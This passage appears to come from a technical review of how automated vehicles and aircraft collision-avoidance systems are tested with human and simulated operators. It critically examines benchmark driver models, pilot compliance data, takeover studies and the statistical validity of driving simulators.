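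The main argument for haptic shared control is that it keeps the driver involved. Abbink and colleagues reason that a driver who continuously feels what the machine is about to do will understand the machine better, keep more skill and notice its mistakes sooner than one who waits for a warning. The driver can also overrule the machine at once, without switching it off first. If they are right, shared control would reduce both mode confusion and the dangers of a sudden takeover.

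They acknowledge that nobody had yet proved this. Most of the experiments compared haptic support with manual driving, not with a self-driving car, and many assumed that the machine had chosen the correct path. Researchers had also paid little attention to how people behave after long use. Better lane keeping over a few minutes doesn't show that drivers will catch the machine's errors.

Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, studied the use of haptic shared control when an automated car returns control to the driver. *How simulators are solving the challenge of control handovers* (De Vries, 2021) summarises the results. Thirty people rode in a simulated car at 100 km/h and had to change lanes to avoid a stopped vehicle. In some runs the automation let go completely at the takeover request, and in others it kept helping with reduced force. With the continued help, drivers swerved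 less and kept a greater distance behind the stopped vehicle, but they passed closer to its side. They did not react faster, and their questionnaire answers were no different.

De Vries presents this as a success for shared control. The steadier steering supports that view, but the smaller gap beside the stopped vehicle could be a disadvantage if its door opened. De Vries supervised the thesis for Cruden, the company whose simulator van Dintel used.

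In a debate among De Winter and colleagues, one argues for haptic shared control in driving, and another replies that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. They compromise by concluding that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This is plausible, because a driver's hand on the wheel adds little when the machine can handle an empty motorway by itself. But they reached this conclusion through debate, and they found only a few studies that had tested the two approaches side by side. Researchers would have to follow drivers for months to find out whether shared control preserves skill, and in the 2015 experiment each person used each type of support for just over seven minutes.

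## Simulated operators in place of people

Suppose a collision-avoidance system for drones lets one encounter in 100,000 end in a collision. Testers who want to see 100 collisions must run about ten million encounters, far more than human participants could fly. They can run that many with a simulated operator, a computer model that stands in for the human operator.

A model also lets testers repeat a test exactly. A human participant can meet a fault unprepared only once, but testers can give a model the same fault twice, change one setting of the AI system in between, and know that the change caused any difference in the result. Nobody gets hurt if the simulated pilot does something reckless. The HIFuzz team used a simple program of this kind to find dangerous flights before a person tried any of them.

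Researchers model people for two purposes. A benchmark model drives in place of the AI system, in the same traffic, so that testers can see whether a careful human would have avoided a crash. An operator model works with the AI system, receiving its warnings, following or ignoring them, and taking over control. Only an operator model can provide evidence about how a person and the AI system work together. A benchmark model may show that a Level 3 car brakes as well as an attentive driver, but not whether the person in the seat would respond to a takeover request.

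### The reference drivers in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of Level 3 cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. It requires these cars to manage risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver and offers two benchmark models of that driver as guidance. A European Commission publication, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, explains that the models separate preventable situations, in which the car has to avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones.

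Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out the rules of both models and tested them. When another car cuts in from the next lane, the first model works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane.
2. It then waits 1.15 seconds, made up of 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking.
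3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

The second model uses fuzzy logic, which grades danger from 0 to 1 instead of applying a fixed threshold. It predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² while gentle braking can still avoid a collision, and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. Like the first model, it cannot steer.

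The fixed delay in the first model is a problem when the other car moves across quickly. Suppose that this car is 1.8 metres wide and its lane is 3.5 metres wide. It reaches the lane line 0.475 metres after it leaves the zone that the model ignores. If it moves sideways at *v* metres per second, then by the time the model can brake it is over the line by

1.15v − 0.475 metres

That distance is 0.1 metres at a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, but 1.25 metres at 1.5 m/s. An attentive person can see that a car is coming across fast and brake sooner.

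Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded thousands of volunteers driving on American roads. In each, a car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers deleted the braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested began to brake and took over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The first model avoided 21 of those crashes. In the other three, the car cutting in was moving sideways relatively fast. The model reacted in 34 of the 38 events, and in 27 of these it braked later than the real driver. The fuzzy model had no crashes and braked earlier than the driver in 28 of the 38 events. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

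The comparison uses near-crashes, in which the driver by definition avoided a crash. Leaving out the crashes cannot have favoured the humans much, because only three of the 685 events that the researchers started from were crashes. The drivers were also unusually young, and most had entered the sample because they had to brake hard, so a competent and careful driver should have done better.

If the first model is the benchmark, an AI system could have those three crashes and still pass, because the rules would class them as unpreventable even though a real driver prevented each one. The fuzzy model can set the standard too high. If it slows down for a harmless wobble and the other car happens to cut in two seconds later, it avoids a crash that a good human driver might not have avoided.

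### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo judges its Level 4 system against NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written by Waymo employees, describes how the model sets the pass mark in situations that another road user has caused. The model's response times come from data on human drivers, but it never looks away from the road, and the authors concede that no such population of drivers exists. It also benefits from hindsight, because the software tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts whichever turned out best. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

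This is a demanding standard for reactions, although Waymo applies it to groups of scenarios and lets its system do worse than NIEON in some of them. The test also leaves out failures of the system itself, such as a broken sensor.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the company said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, whereas its model showed that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) remarks that it's "not that simple", and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that the car and the model both brake at 7 m/s². Slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres, and slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. The car therefore started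 to brake about 2.3 metres sooner, which at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) is

2.3 / 7.6 ≈ 0.3 seconds

The whole advantage comes from 0.3 seconds of response time, so an error of that size in the model would erase it. The comparison also holds the approach speed fixed. A driver with a one-second response time who had approached at 13 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A careful driver might well slow down outside a school at drop-off time, and a model of reactions alone cannot show this.

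Waymo (2026) has since announced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which it says can also model how a driver anticipates trouble. The underlying research, a collaboration between Waymo and TU Delft, appears in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). The simulated driver predicts many possible paths for the other car and at first gives more weight to those that obey the traffic rules. As events depart from its predictions and preferred outcomes, it accumulates "surprise", and when the total reaches a threshold it searches for a new plan. It can consider only a limited number of plans, and it takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

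Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human data from two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further changes at a junction where another car fails to give way. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of 26 people in each version of the scenario. This is good evidence that the model can handle a traffic situation it was not fitted to.

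However, a realistic model is not necessarily a suitable benchmark. When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut this to 52% but made it less like a human driver. If a regulator used the realistic version as the benchmark, an autonomous car could crash in four out of five such encounters and still meet that standard.

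The model's reaction times also varied less than people's, because every run used the same settings. In the harder version of the junction test, about 10% of participants crashed without reacting, which the model does not reproduce. A simulated operator with this flaw would give misleading results in takeover tests, where most of the danger comes from the slowest drivers.

### Pilots who do not follow the advice

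Aviation has relied on simulated operators for longer. Airliners carry TCAS, a conventional automated collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its algorithms assume a standard pilot who, according to the *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, responds to the first instruction after five seconds and then accelerates at a fixed rate to the required vertical speed.

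Suppose an instruction to climb at 25 feet per second comes 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet, and a pilot who complies accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared. The standard pilot gains about 460 feet in that time, a pilot who waits 12 seconds gains about 290, and one who ignores the instruction gains nothing.

Real pilots often respond differently from the standard pilot model. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of the instructions as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of the instructions correctly. *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) cites research in which only 13%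 of responses matched the model that the developers of TCAS had assumed.

Such a gap can dominate the result of a simulation. Suppose that a system cuts the chance of a collision to 2% of what it would otherwise be, provided the pilot obeys. If a third of pilots ignore it, the remaining risk is

(2/3 × 2%) + (1/3 × 100%) ≈ 35%

which is 17 times as high as a simulation with perfectly obedient pilots would suggest. The real difference may be smaller, since some pilots probably ignore an instruction because they can see the other aircraft and know it is no threat. To find out, testers need a model in which the pilot's response depends on the encounter. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, criticise the usual models because they ignore the geometry of the encounter and the way the system issues its alerts, and warn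 that simulations may underestimate the risk of collision as a result.

The pilot of a drone sits on the ground and has more choices to make. For example, NASA's DAIDALUS shows which turns and climbs would keep the drone clear of other aircraft. The pilot chooses one and decides when to return to the route. In a simulation without people, a model must make these choices. *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) describes one such model, which is available as software called MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Detect and Avoid Evaluation of Guidance, Alerting, and Surveillance (DEGAS) pilot model*. Human-in-the-loop tests can supply the data for such models. *UAS Pilot Traffic Avoidance Maneuver Preferences, Response Times, and ATC Interaction Decisions* (Williams, Caddigan and Zingale, 2018) analyses how quickly drone pilots responded,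 and which manoeuvres they chose, with four traffic displays.

Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2023), in *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, built a more detailed simulated pilot for ACAS Xu, a newer drone system. ACAS Xu does not learn from data, but it counts as an AI system because its designers derived its advice by optimisation. The simulated pilot has its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong. It decides whether and how to respond, after some delay and with a gentle or strong manoeuvre. Testers can fix these properties or draw them at random.

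In a later study, *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (2024), the same researchers found that two drones could get stuck in a cycle, turning away from each other, returning to their routes and meeting again without managing to pass. Whether this happened depended on the geometry of the encounter and the settings of the pilot model. A real pilot might or might not break the cycle after the second attempt. Stroeve and colleagues recommend a broad study of how the results change with the pilot model's settings. Testers should surely do at least this before they quote a single figure for risk.

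Engineers can build the same assumptions about pilots into both the design and the test. If they tune a system for a pilot who responds in five seconds and then test it with a simulated pilot who also responds in five seconds, the system will do well in the test no matter how real pilots behave.

### A model of the first seconds after a takeover

Cognitive models are also meant to reproduce what happens in a person's mind between a warning and a response. Sun and colleagues built one for the seconds after a driver takes over from an automated car. It assumes bounded rationality, meaning that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they can perceive and how quickly they can act.

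The simulated driver misjudges distances to other cars. Each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of

σ(r) = min(√(σ₀² + (kr)²), σₘₐₓ)

where *r* is the true distance, σ₀ is the error at close range, *k* determines how fast the error grows with distance, and σₘₐₓ is its upper limit. The driver also dislikes rushing towards the vehicle ahead, and incurs a penalty of

c × tanh(1 / τ)

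where τ is the estimated time until it reaches that vehicle and *c* is the strength of the aversion. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty never exceeds *c*. Finally, every action takes effect after a delay of up to two seconds.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, without any recordings of people driving, to train a neural network to drive under these limits. On simulated motorways, it earned points for making progress and reaching its destination, and lost points for crashing or leaving the road. The researchers kept changing the four settings (σ₀, σₘₐₓ, *c* and the delay) during the second half of training so that one network could imitate many kinds of driver.

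The model uses human data when it adapts to a particular driver. The software keeps 20 candidate combinations of the four settings. It simulates the last half second of driving with each, compares the results with what the driver did, and gives more weight to the candidates that came closest. It then simulates the next three seconds and issues a warning if it predicts a collision. Twenty candidates is not many, since trying just two values of each setting would take 16.

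The 41 participants came from a local university and had an average age of 23. They sat in the cockpit of a production car, surrounded by a projected motorway. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before it reached roadworks in its lane. Before the request, participants watched the road or a video, played a game on a phone or read a book. The researchers scripted the requests and describe no machine learning in the driving system, so the only machine learning they describe is in the model of the driver.

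Each person took over 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers. Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, which they say is 57.3% of all the collisions. That implies about 349 collisions, or more than one in four takeovers. Participants in the TU Delft takeover experiment had no crashes, so the crash rate in one scenario can't be used as a general crash rate for drivers.

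The table shows how often three models predicted the collision in time. The second used the same kind of network as the first, but without the human limits, and the third assumed that every car would keep its speed and direction.

| Warning at least this long before the collision | Adaptive model | No human limits | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
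| 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The human limits evidently help, but the test contained only collisions, so a model that warned all the time would have scored 100%. Sun and colleagues do not report how often their model raised false alarms, which matters outside the laboratory. If one takeover in 1,000 led to a collision and the model wrongly warned in 10% of the others, more than 99% of its warnings would be false.

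The researchers also checked whether the inferred settings reflected real changes in the driver's mind. Periods when the model inferred unusually poor perception usually overlapped with unusual eye movements. But any overlap counted as a match, and the criteria for "unusual" were generous. For one measure of gaze spread, they included the lowest 10% and the highest 25% of values. Many matches could have occurred by chance, and the paper gives no estimate of how many did.

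Even if the model predicts well, it cannot yet replace participants. It adjusts its settings to a real person's driving, so it can warn that this driver is about to crash, but testers without a driver would have to choose the settings themselves. The model also does not account for the form of the takeover request. The experiment included eight kinds of request, which differed in loudness, text and information about the danger, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these affect the driver's state in a way the model cannot process. A company therefore could not use the model to choose between two warnings, which is one of the main reasons to test people with a machine.

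### The argument for substitution

The case for replacing participants with models comes down to a short argument:

1. The model responds as people did in past tests.
2. People will respond to the new machine as they did in those tests.
3. Therefore the model responds as people will respond to the new machine.

Researchers can check the first premise, and Schumann and colleagues did so carefully. The second premise is much weaker because people adapt their behaviour to the machine.

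It is weakest for models that learn only by imitation. As *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* explains, the simplest of these adjust themselves to minimise

(1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where *sᵢ* is a recorded situation, *aᵢ* is what the person did, π(*sᵢ*) is what the model would do, and ℓ measures the difference. A situation that nobody recorded contributes nothing to the sum, so the training does nothing to make the model's behaviour there realistic. This is why a model can match recorded driving closely and still behave implausibly when the situation changes. The survey complains that earlier reviews neglected this requirement, which it calls "counterfactual validity under intervention". Its own scope excludes handovers between car and driver, where the requirement is hardest to meet.

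Defenders of cognitive models can argue that their models represent causes of behaviour, such as limited eyesight and slow foot movements, that stay the same when the machine changes. The junction test partly supports this argument. It showed that the model could cope with new traffic, but it did not test the model with a new machine, because participants drove by hand, as drivers had in the simulator data behind the model. Participants' behaviour also changed when they met the scenario again, and Schumann and colleagues used only their first responses.

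Attention is the hardest thing to carry over from one machine to another. Imagine that researchers fit a model to drivers whose assistance system fails every 20 minutes. (All the figures in this example are invented.) These drivers are paying attention at 90% of the failures. They mishandle 2% of failures when attentive and 50% when not, so the overall share is

(0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 6.8%

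A company now uses the model to judge a system that fails once every 20 months, or about every 600 hours for someone who drives an hour a day. The model predicts one mishandled failure in 600 / 0.068, or about 8,800 hours. But drivers who have seen no failure for a year and a half may have stopped watching. If only 30% are attentive, they mishandle 35.6% of failures, or about one every 1,700 hours, five times as often as predicted. The model may well have a setting for attention, but nobody has measured the right value, and running more simulations will not reveal it.

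The company can still use the model to compare the two systems, though not to support the figure of 8,800 hours. If it assumes that no driver is paying attention, the model gives one mishandled failure in 1,200 hours for the new system. The old system, with its attentive drivers, produced one about every five hours, so the new one is clearly better on any of these assumptions. Even 1,200 may be too optimistic, because the 50% came from drivers who had practised three times an hour, and a driver whose last takeover was 20 months ago may have forgotten how to do it.

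### Checking the model's results with people

The best defense of simulation is that researchers don't have to rely on the model alone. It can search millions of cases, and people can then try the ones in which it failed. Underhill and Weinert (2021) note in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* that aviation researchers often validate mass simulations with human-in-the-loop experiments and flight tests.

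These checks work well against false alarms. If the model crashes and participants easily avoid the crash, the testers learn that the model is too clumsy. But the checks miss encounters in which people would fail and the model does not. Suppose a model fails in 1,000 of a million simulated encounters, and people would fail in one in 1,000 of the rest. People would then fail in another 999 encounters, almost as many as the model did, but the testers would not check them because the model handled them safely.

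Testers can reduce this problem by also giving participants some randomly chosen encounters that the model handled safely. But 300 such trials without a failure would show only that people fail in less than about 1% of these encounters, so there could still be almost 10,000 failures. It makes more sense to concentrate on encounters that the model barely handled safely, or in which a small change to its settings led to a crash.

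Even then, participants who are new to the system cannot show how closely a driver watches the road after 20 months without a failure.

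## Whether simulator results hold outside the simulator

Replacing a simulated operator with a live participant removes one source of error, but the participant is still in a simulator. Researchers describe how well a simulator matches reality in terms of physical and behavioural validity. Physical validity concerns the equipment, such as the layout of the cab and the way the simulated car moves. Behavioural validity is high if people act in the simulator as they would on the road. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, call behavioural validity arguably the most important form of validity for evaluating a specific task.

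Behavioural validity can be absolute or relative. Suppose adding a sound to a takeover request cuts the average takeover time from 4 seconds to 3 in a simulator. If the times on the road are also 4 and 3 seconds, the simulator has absolute validity for this measure. If they are 3 and 2.5 seconds, it has only relative validity, because the sound helps in both places but by different amounts. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two warnings, but not for showing that drivers can manage with a seven-second time budget or that 90% of them can control a fault, because those claims depend on the actual numbers.

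### Why a realistic simulator can mislead

Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, used a state-of-the-art simulator with eight actuators to move the cockpit and a projected scene covering 250 degrees around the driver. But the simulated road had no sideways slope, an omission that a driver would have trouble spotting on the screen. Drivers who tested a lane-centring system in a real car commented that it behaved differently on the left and right sides of the lane, and they rated it as more consistent in the simulator. The researchers suspect that the missing slope was the reason.

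The same simulator shortcoming can matter for one task and not for another. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of three types of display in a German driving simulator. The display affected how easily drivers could read traffic signs and how they drove towards a speed limit sign, but made no significant difference when they approached a stop sign. Himmels and colleagues therefore warn that a validation result becomes less credible when researchers apply it to another simulator, measure or setting. They point out that aviation has an international standard for what a flight simulator must reproduce for each use, while driving simulators lack one.

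Participants also know that they will not get hurt, as *The validity of a low cost simulator* notes, and better equipment cannot change that. Their behavior therefore depends a lot on how absorbed they are in the drive. The lack of danger might make them careless, but it could also make them unusually obedient, since they have nothing to do except follow the instructions.

### Takeovers in a simulator and on a motorway

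Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 people in a stationary simulator with 12 others who drove a Tesla on English motorways using Autopilot, with a safety driver beside them. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, and Eriksson and colleagues do not say how much of its behaviour was learned. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a display prompted the driver to take control or hand it back to the automation. The requests were not urgent, and the researchers told drivers to act only when they felt it was safe.

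| Median time | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| To resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| To hand over control | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Eriksson and colleagues found that drivers resumed control about 1.5 seconds sooner on the motorway than in the simulator, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. They still found strong evidence of relative validity, because the times in the two settings correlated at 0.97.

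They calculated this figure in an unusual way. They matched each motorway driver with a simulator driver of similar age, sex and experience, and discarded some responses so that both drivers in a pair had the same number. They then pooled the responses from each setting, sorted each pool from fastest to slowest, and correlated the two sorted lists. This method compared the fastest response in the simulator with the fastest on the road, even if the two drivers had not been matched.

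Five invented pairs of drivers show what sorting does:

| Pair | Simulator | Road | Road, after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| B | 4 s | 3.5 s | 2.0 s |
| C | 5 s | 5.0 s | 3.0 s |
| D | 6 s | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| E | 7 s | 3.0 s | 5.0 s |

The correlation between two lists *x* and *y* is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the original pairs, the top of the fraction is zero, so the simulator times say nothing about the road times. After sorting, the correlation is

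8.5 / √(10 × 7.5) ≈ 0.98

even though nobody has driven any differently. Two lists in ascending order always rise together. The correlation would also stay the same if every simulator time were ten times as long.

Sorting is a legitimate way to check whether two sets of times have a similar shape. Here they did, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. But this similarity doesn't establish relative validity, which requires an effect that researchers can compare in both places. The only such effect in this study is the difference in time between resuming control and handing it over. Resuming control took longer than handing it over in the simulator, but was marginally quicker on the motorway. The motorway difference is too small to mean much, but the study contains no rank order that held in both places.

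Eriksson and colleagues did not sort the workload ratings, and the correlation for overall workload was −0.03. This low correlation is not evidence against the simulator, because each pair consisted of two different people, who had no particular reason to give similar ratings. Researchers would have to test the same people in the simulator and on the road to find out whether a driver who is slow in one is also slow in the other.

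The 1.5-second difference is hard to interpret too. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen in the centre console, while Tesla drivers could push a stalk beside the wheel, brake or steer. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training for insurance reasons and, unlike the simulator drivers, had used driver assistance before. Eriksson and colleagues think these factors explain only a small part of the 1.5 seconds, because older studies also found that people operated in-car devices faster on the road. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot separate the causes.

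They also appear to have overstated how certain the difference is. They say they compared each participant's median time, but they report a test statistic, Z, of −10.4. With groups of 26 and 12 people, Z cannot be further from zero than about 4.9, so the test evidently counted every response as if it came from a different person.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that well-practised drivers typically resume control of a real car in about three seconds when nothing is urgent, though a few take much longer. The slowest response took 15.4 seconds on the motorway and 25.8 seconds in the simulator. Eriksson and colleagues sensibly advise designers to plan for slow drivers rather than the average driver.

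### Two interfaces on a test track

*Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Albers, 2024) is a better test of relative validity because it compares two designs both in a simulator and on a test track. Fifty-two people used a stationary simulator, and 61 others drove an instrumented car on the track, following nearly the same procedure. In each setting, about half the participants had an interface that followed published design guidelines, and the rest had one that deliberately broke them. Near the end of the drive, the car issued a takeover request six seconds before it would start emergency braking. The table gives the average takeover times.

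| Interface | Simulator | Test track |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the guidelines | 4.90 s | 3.49 s |
| Breaks the guidelines | 6.14 s | 9.07 s |

Drivers responded sooner with the better interface both in the simulator and on the track, so a company could have used the simulator to choose between the two interfaces. But the difference was 1.2 seconds in the simulator and 5.6 seconds on the track. A company that tested only the poor interface, and only in the simulator, would have concluded that the average driver responded slightly too late. On the track, the average driver responded three seconds too late, not counting the three who never responded.

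A conversion factor that corrects for such differences in one design can fail badly for another. The motorway times in Eriksson and colleagues' study were about 0.68 times the simulator times. Multiplying Albers' simulator results by that factor gives 3.3 seconds for the good interface, close to the 3.5 seconds measured on the track. For the poor interface it gives 4.1 seconds, less than half the real figure. The comparison is rough, since one study reports medians and the other means.

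Albers also found that people supervising the car at Level 2, when they were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, received fewer warnings for letting go in the simulator than on the track. Two participants received one warning each in the simulator, while 17 received a total of 44 on the track. The equipment may account for some of this, but the difference is also consistent with participants being unusually obedient in a simulator. Laboratory tests could therefore understate how much people overrely on automation.

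An effect measured in a simulator can be larger or smaller than the real one. In *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, a display that helped drivers catch green lights reduced speeding in the simulator and, to a lesser extent, in real traffic.

### Reactions and decisions

The type of behaviour also matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) used drone footage of traffic to rebuild situations from German motorways in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and had 25 participants drive through them. When another car cut in, participants braked realistically in 89% of cases. They did worse on manoeuvres that required planning ahead, which they tended to start too early and in 26% of cases did not carry out at all.

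Rebling and colleagues attribute this largely to the simulator's narrow field of view and lack of a rear view. Drivers can react to a car cutting in using only the view ahead, but they need mirrors to plan a lane change. The researchers conclude that this simulator is already effective for validating systems that depend on quick reactions. The scenarios they list are lane changes, cut-ins and curves, so their evidence does not support extending that conclusion to takeovers, which can require both a quick reaction and a decision about which lane is free.

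### A non-significant difference does not show a match

Wei and colleagues asked 22 professional drivers, all men, to rate two steering-assistance systems. One steers the car back when it nears the edge of the lane, and the other keeps it centred. The drivers tried both systems in a car on a proving ground, then in a simulator that ran the same control software. Wei and colleagues describe no learning in either system. The drivers rated each system overall on interaction, safety and performance. None of these six ratings differed significantly between the car and the simulator, and the researchers concluded that the simulator had absolute validity for these ratings.

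That conclusion does not follow. A significance test asks whether the data would be surprising if there were no real difference. If they would not be, the difference may be zero, or the study may be too small to detect it. Wei and colleagues measured the size of each difference as

r = |Z| / √n

where *n* is the number of drivers, and regarded values around 0.3 as medium. At their chosen significance level, |Z| has to reach 1.645. With 22 drivers, *r* therefore has to reach

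1.645 / √22 ≈ 0.35

so a difference of 0.3 could not have been significant. One of the six had an *r* of 0.32. With only ten drivers, the threshold would have been 0.52, and even a difference that the researchers regard as large could have passed as a match. Under this reasoning, the easiest way to validate a simulator is to test hardly anyone.

The more detailed ratings did differ significantly. Drivers felt that the lane-departure system intervened more weakly in the simulator and that they could override it more easily near the edge of the lane. This matters for controllability, because drivers who can overpower a steering motor in the simulator may still struggle with the same motor in a car.

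Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing driving simulator validity*, searched the literature and found that most of the studies they included had mistakenly inferred validity from non-significant results. They recommend using either equivalence tests or Bayes factors, the latter of which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference".

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the simulator and the road differ until the data show otherwise. Researchers first choose a margin, δ, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two tests, one to rule out a difference of −δ or lower and the other to rule out a difference of +δ or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ, and they can call the results equivalent.

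Suppose that 20 people take over in an average of 4 seconds in a simulator and another 20 take 3 seconds on the road, with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds in both groups. The standard error of the difference is

2.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.79 seconds

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 seconds. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but this does not establish that the simulator is valid, as is usually assumed. Suppose the researchers had set the largest acceptable difference at half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres. The 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3 seconds, far beyond that limit, so they could not conclude that the results match either. They would need more participants to settle the question.

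Even if the true averages were identical, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing this test. With a margin of one second, it would need about 110 in each group. Few simulator studies are that large, which helps to explain why researchers prefer the easier test.

The margin also needs a justification. Albers set it at half a standard deviation, a common convention. For takeover times with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, this would mean ignoring a gap of 1.25 seconds, or 35 metres of travel at 100 km/h. With that margin, Albers found that several measures of where drivers looked were equivalent in the simulator and on the track. Albers did not run the test on takeover times because the difference between simulator and track went in opposite directions for the two interfaces. For the six-second request, the times averaged over both interfaces were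 close, at 5.5 seconds in the simulator and 5.8 on the track, only because these differences largely cancelled out.

### Expecting trouble

The participants in all these comparisons knew that researchers were studying them. Eriksson and colleagues' participants received about 12 requests to resume control in 20 minutes. A driver whose car makes one request every three months would need three years to receive as many. The researchers chose this pace to reduce the effect of novelty and compress experience with the system, but it leaves out the uneventful months between requests.

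Validation studies do not solve this problem, because they compare simulator results with those of a road test, not with everyday driving. If participants expect trouble in both tests, the two sets of results may agree perfectly and still differ from how ordinary users behave.

Testers can reduce expectation by giving each participant a single failure after a long quiet drive, and by including drives in which nothing goes wrong. This makes each result more expensive, because sixty participants who each face one failure provide 60 results, whereas they could provide 720 at Eriksson and colleagues' pace. But those 60 results are closer to what happens when a driver meets an unexpected failure on the road. In the Volvo test-track experiments, half an hour of smooth driving was enough to mislead some drivers.

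### Months of use

Drivers' habits may change over a year of using a system, which is much longer than a half-hour simulator session. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation covering Level 2 cars, warns that the better a system is, the more likely its driver is to trust it and supervise it less over time. The regulation gives no figures for this decline. Tesla drivers have also reported growing complacency, but their reports rest on self-assessment. Recordings of everyday driving, such as ADAS-TO, avoid that problem, but to measure a change in habits, researchers would have to follow the same drivers from their first week with a system.

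A quicker approach would be to recruit people who have owned the same car model for a week, three months or a year, and give each one unexpected failure in a simulator. If the long-term owners did worse, that would be evidence of complacency. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because owners who distrust a system may switch it off and never become long-term users. The owners would also drive more carefully in the laboratory than on the road.

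Manufacturers can keep collecting evidence after a car goes on sale, and Regulation 171 requires them to monitor how their systems operate. The usefulness of this evidence depends largely on which events they count. The regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision, with the system on, that causes an injury requiring medical attention or sets off an airbag or similar device. Looking away for ten seconds without crashing does not meet this definition, although such lapses should become more frequent long before collisions do.

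The European Commission has studied earlier warning signs for automated cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, its researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Manufacturers could track such a measure across a fleet. It would show whether cars were getting into tight situations more often, but manufacturers would need data on drivers' attention to know why.

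### When an update changes the partner

Another problem with following drivers for a year is that the manufacturer may update the software during the study. Drivers would then be using a version that nobody has tested with people, with habits they formed on the old one.

A software update that reduces failures can still do harm if it makes drivers less attentive. If an update halves the number of failures, the driver and software together are safer only if the share of failures that drivers mishandle less than doubles. If drivers relax and mishandle 20% of failures instead of 10%, the benefit disappears. A test of the software alone would measure the drop in failures but not the change in how drivers handle them.

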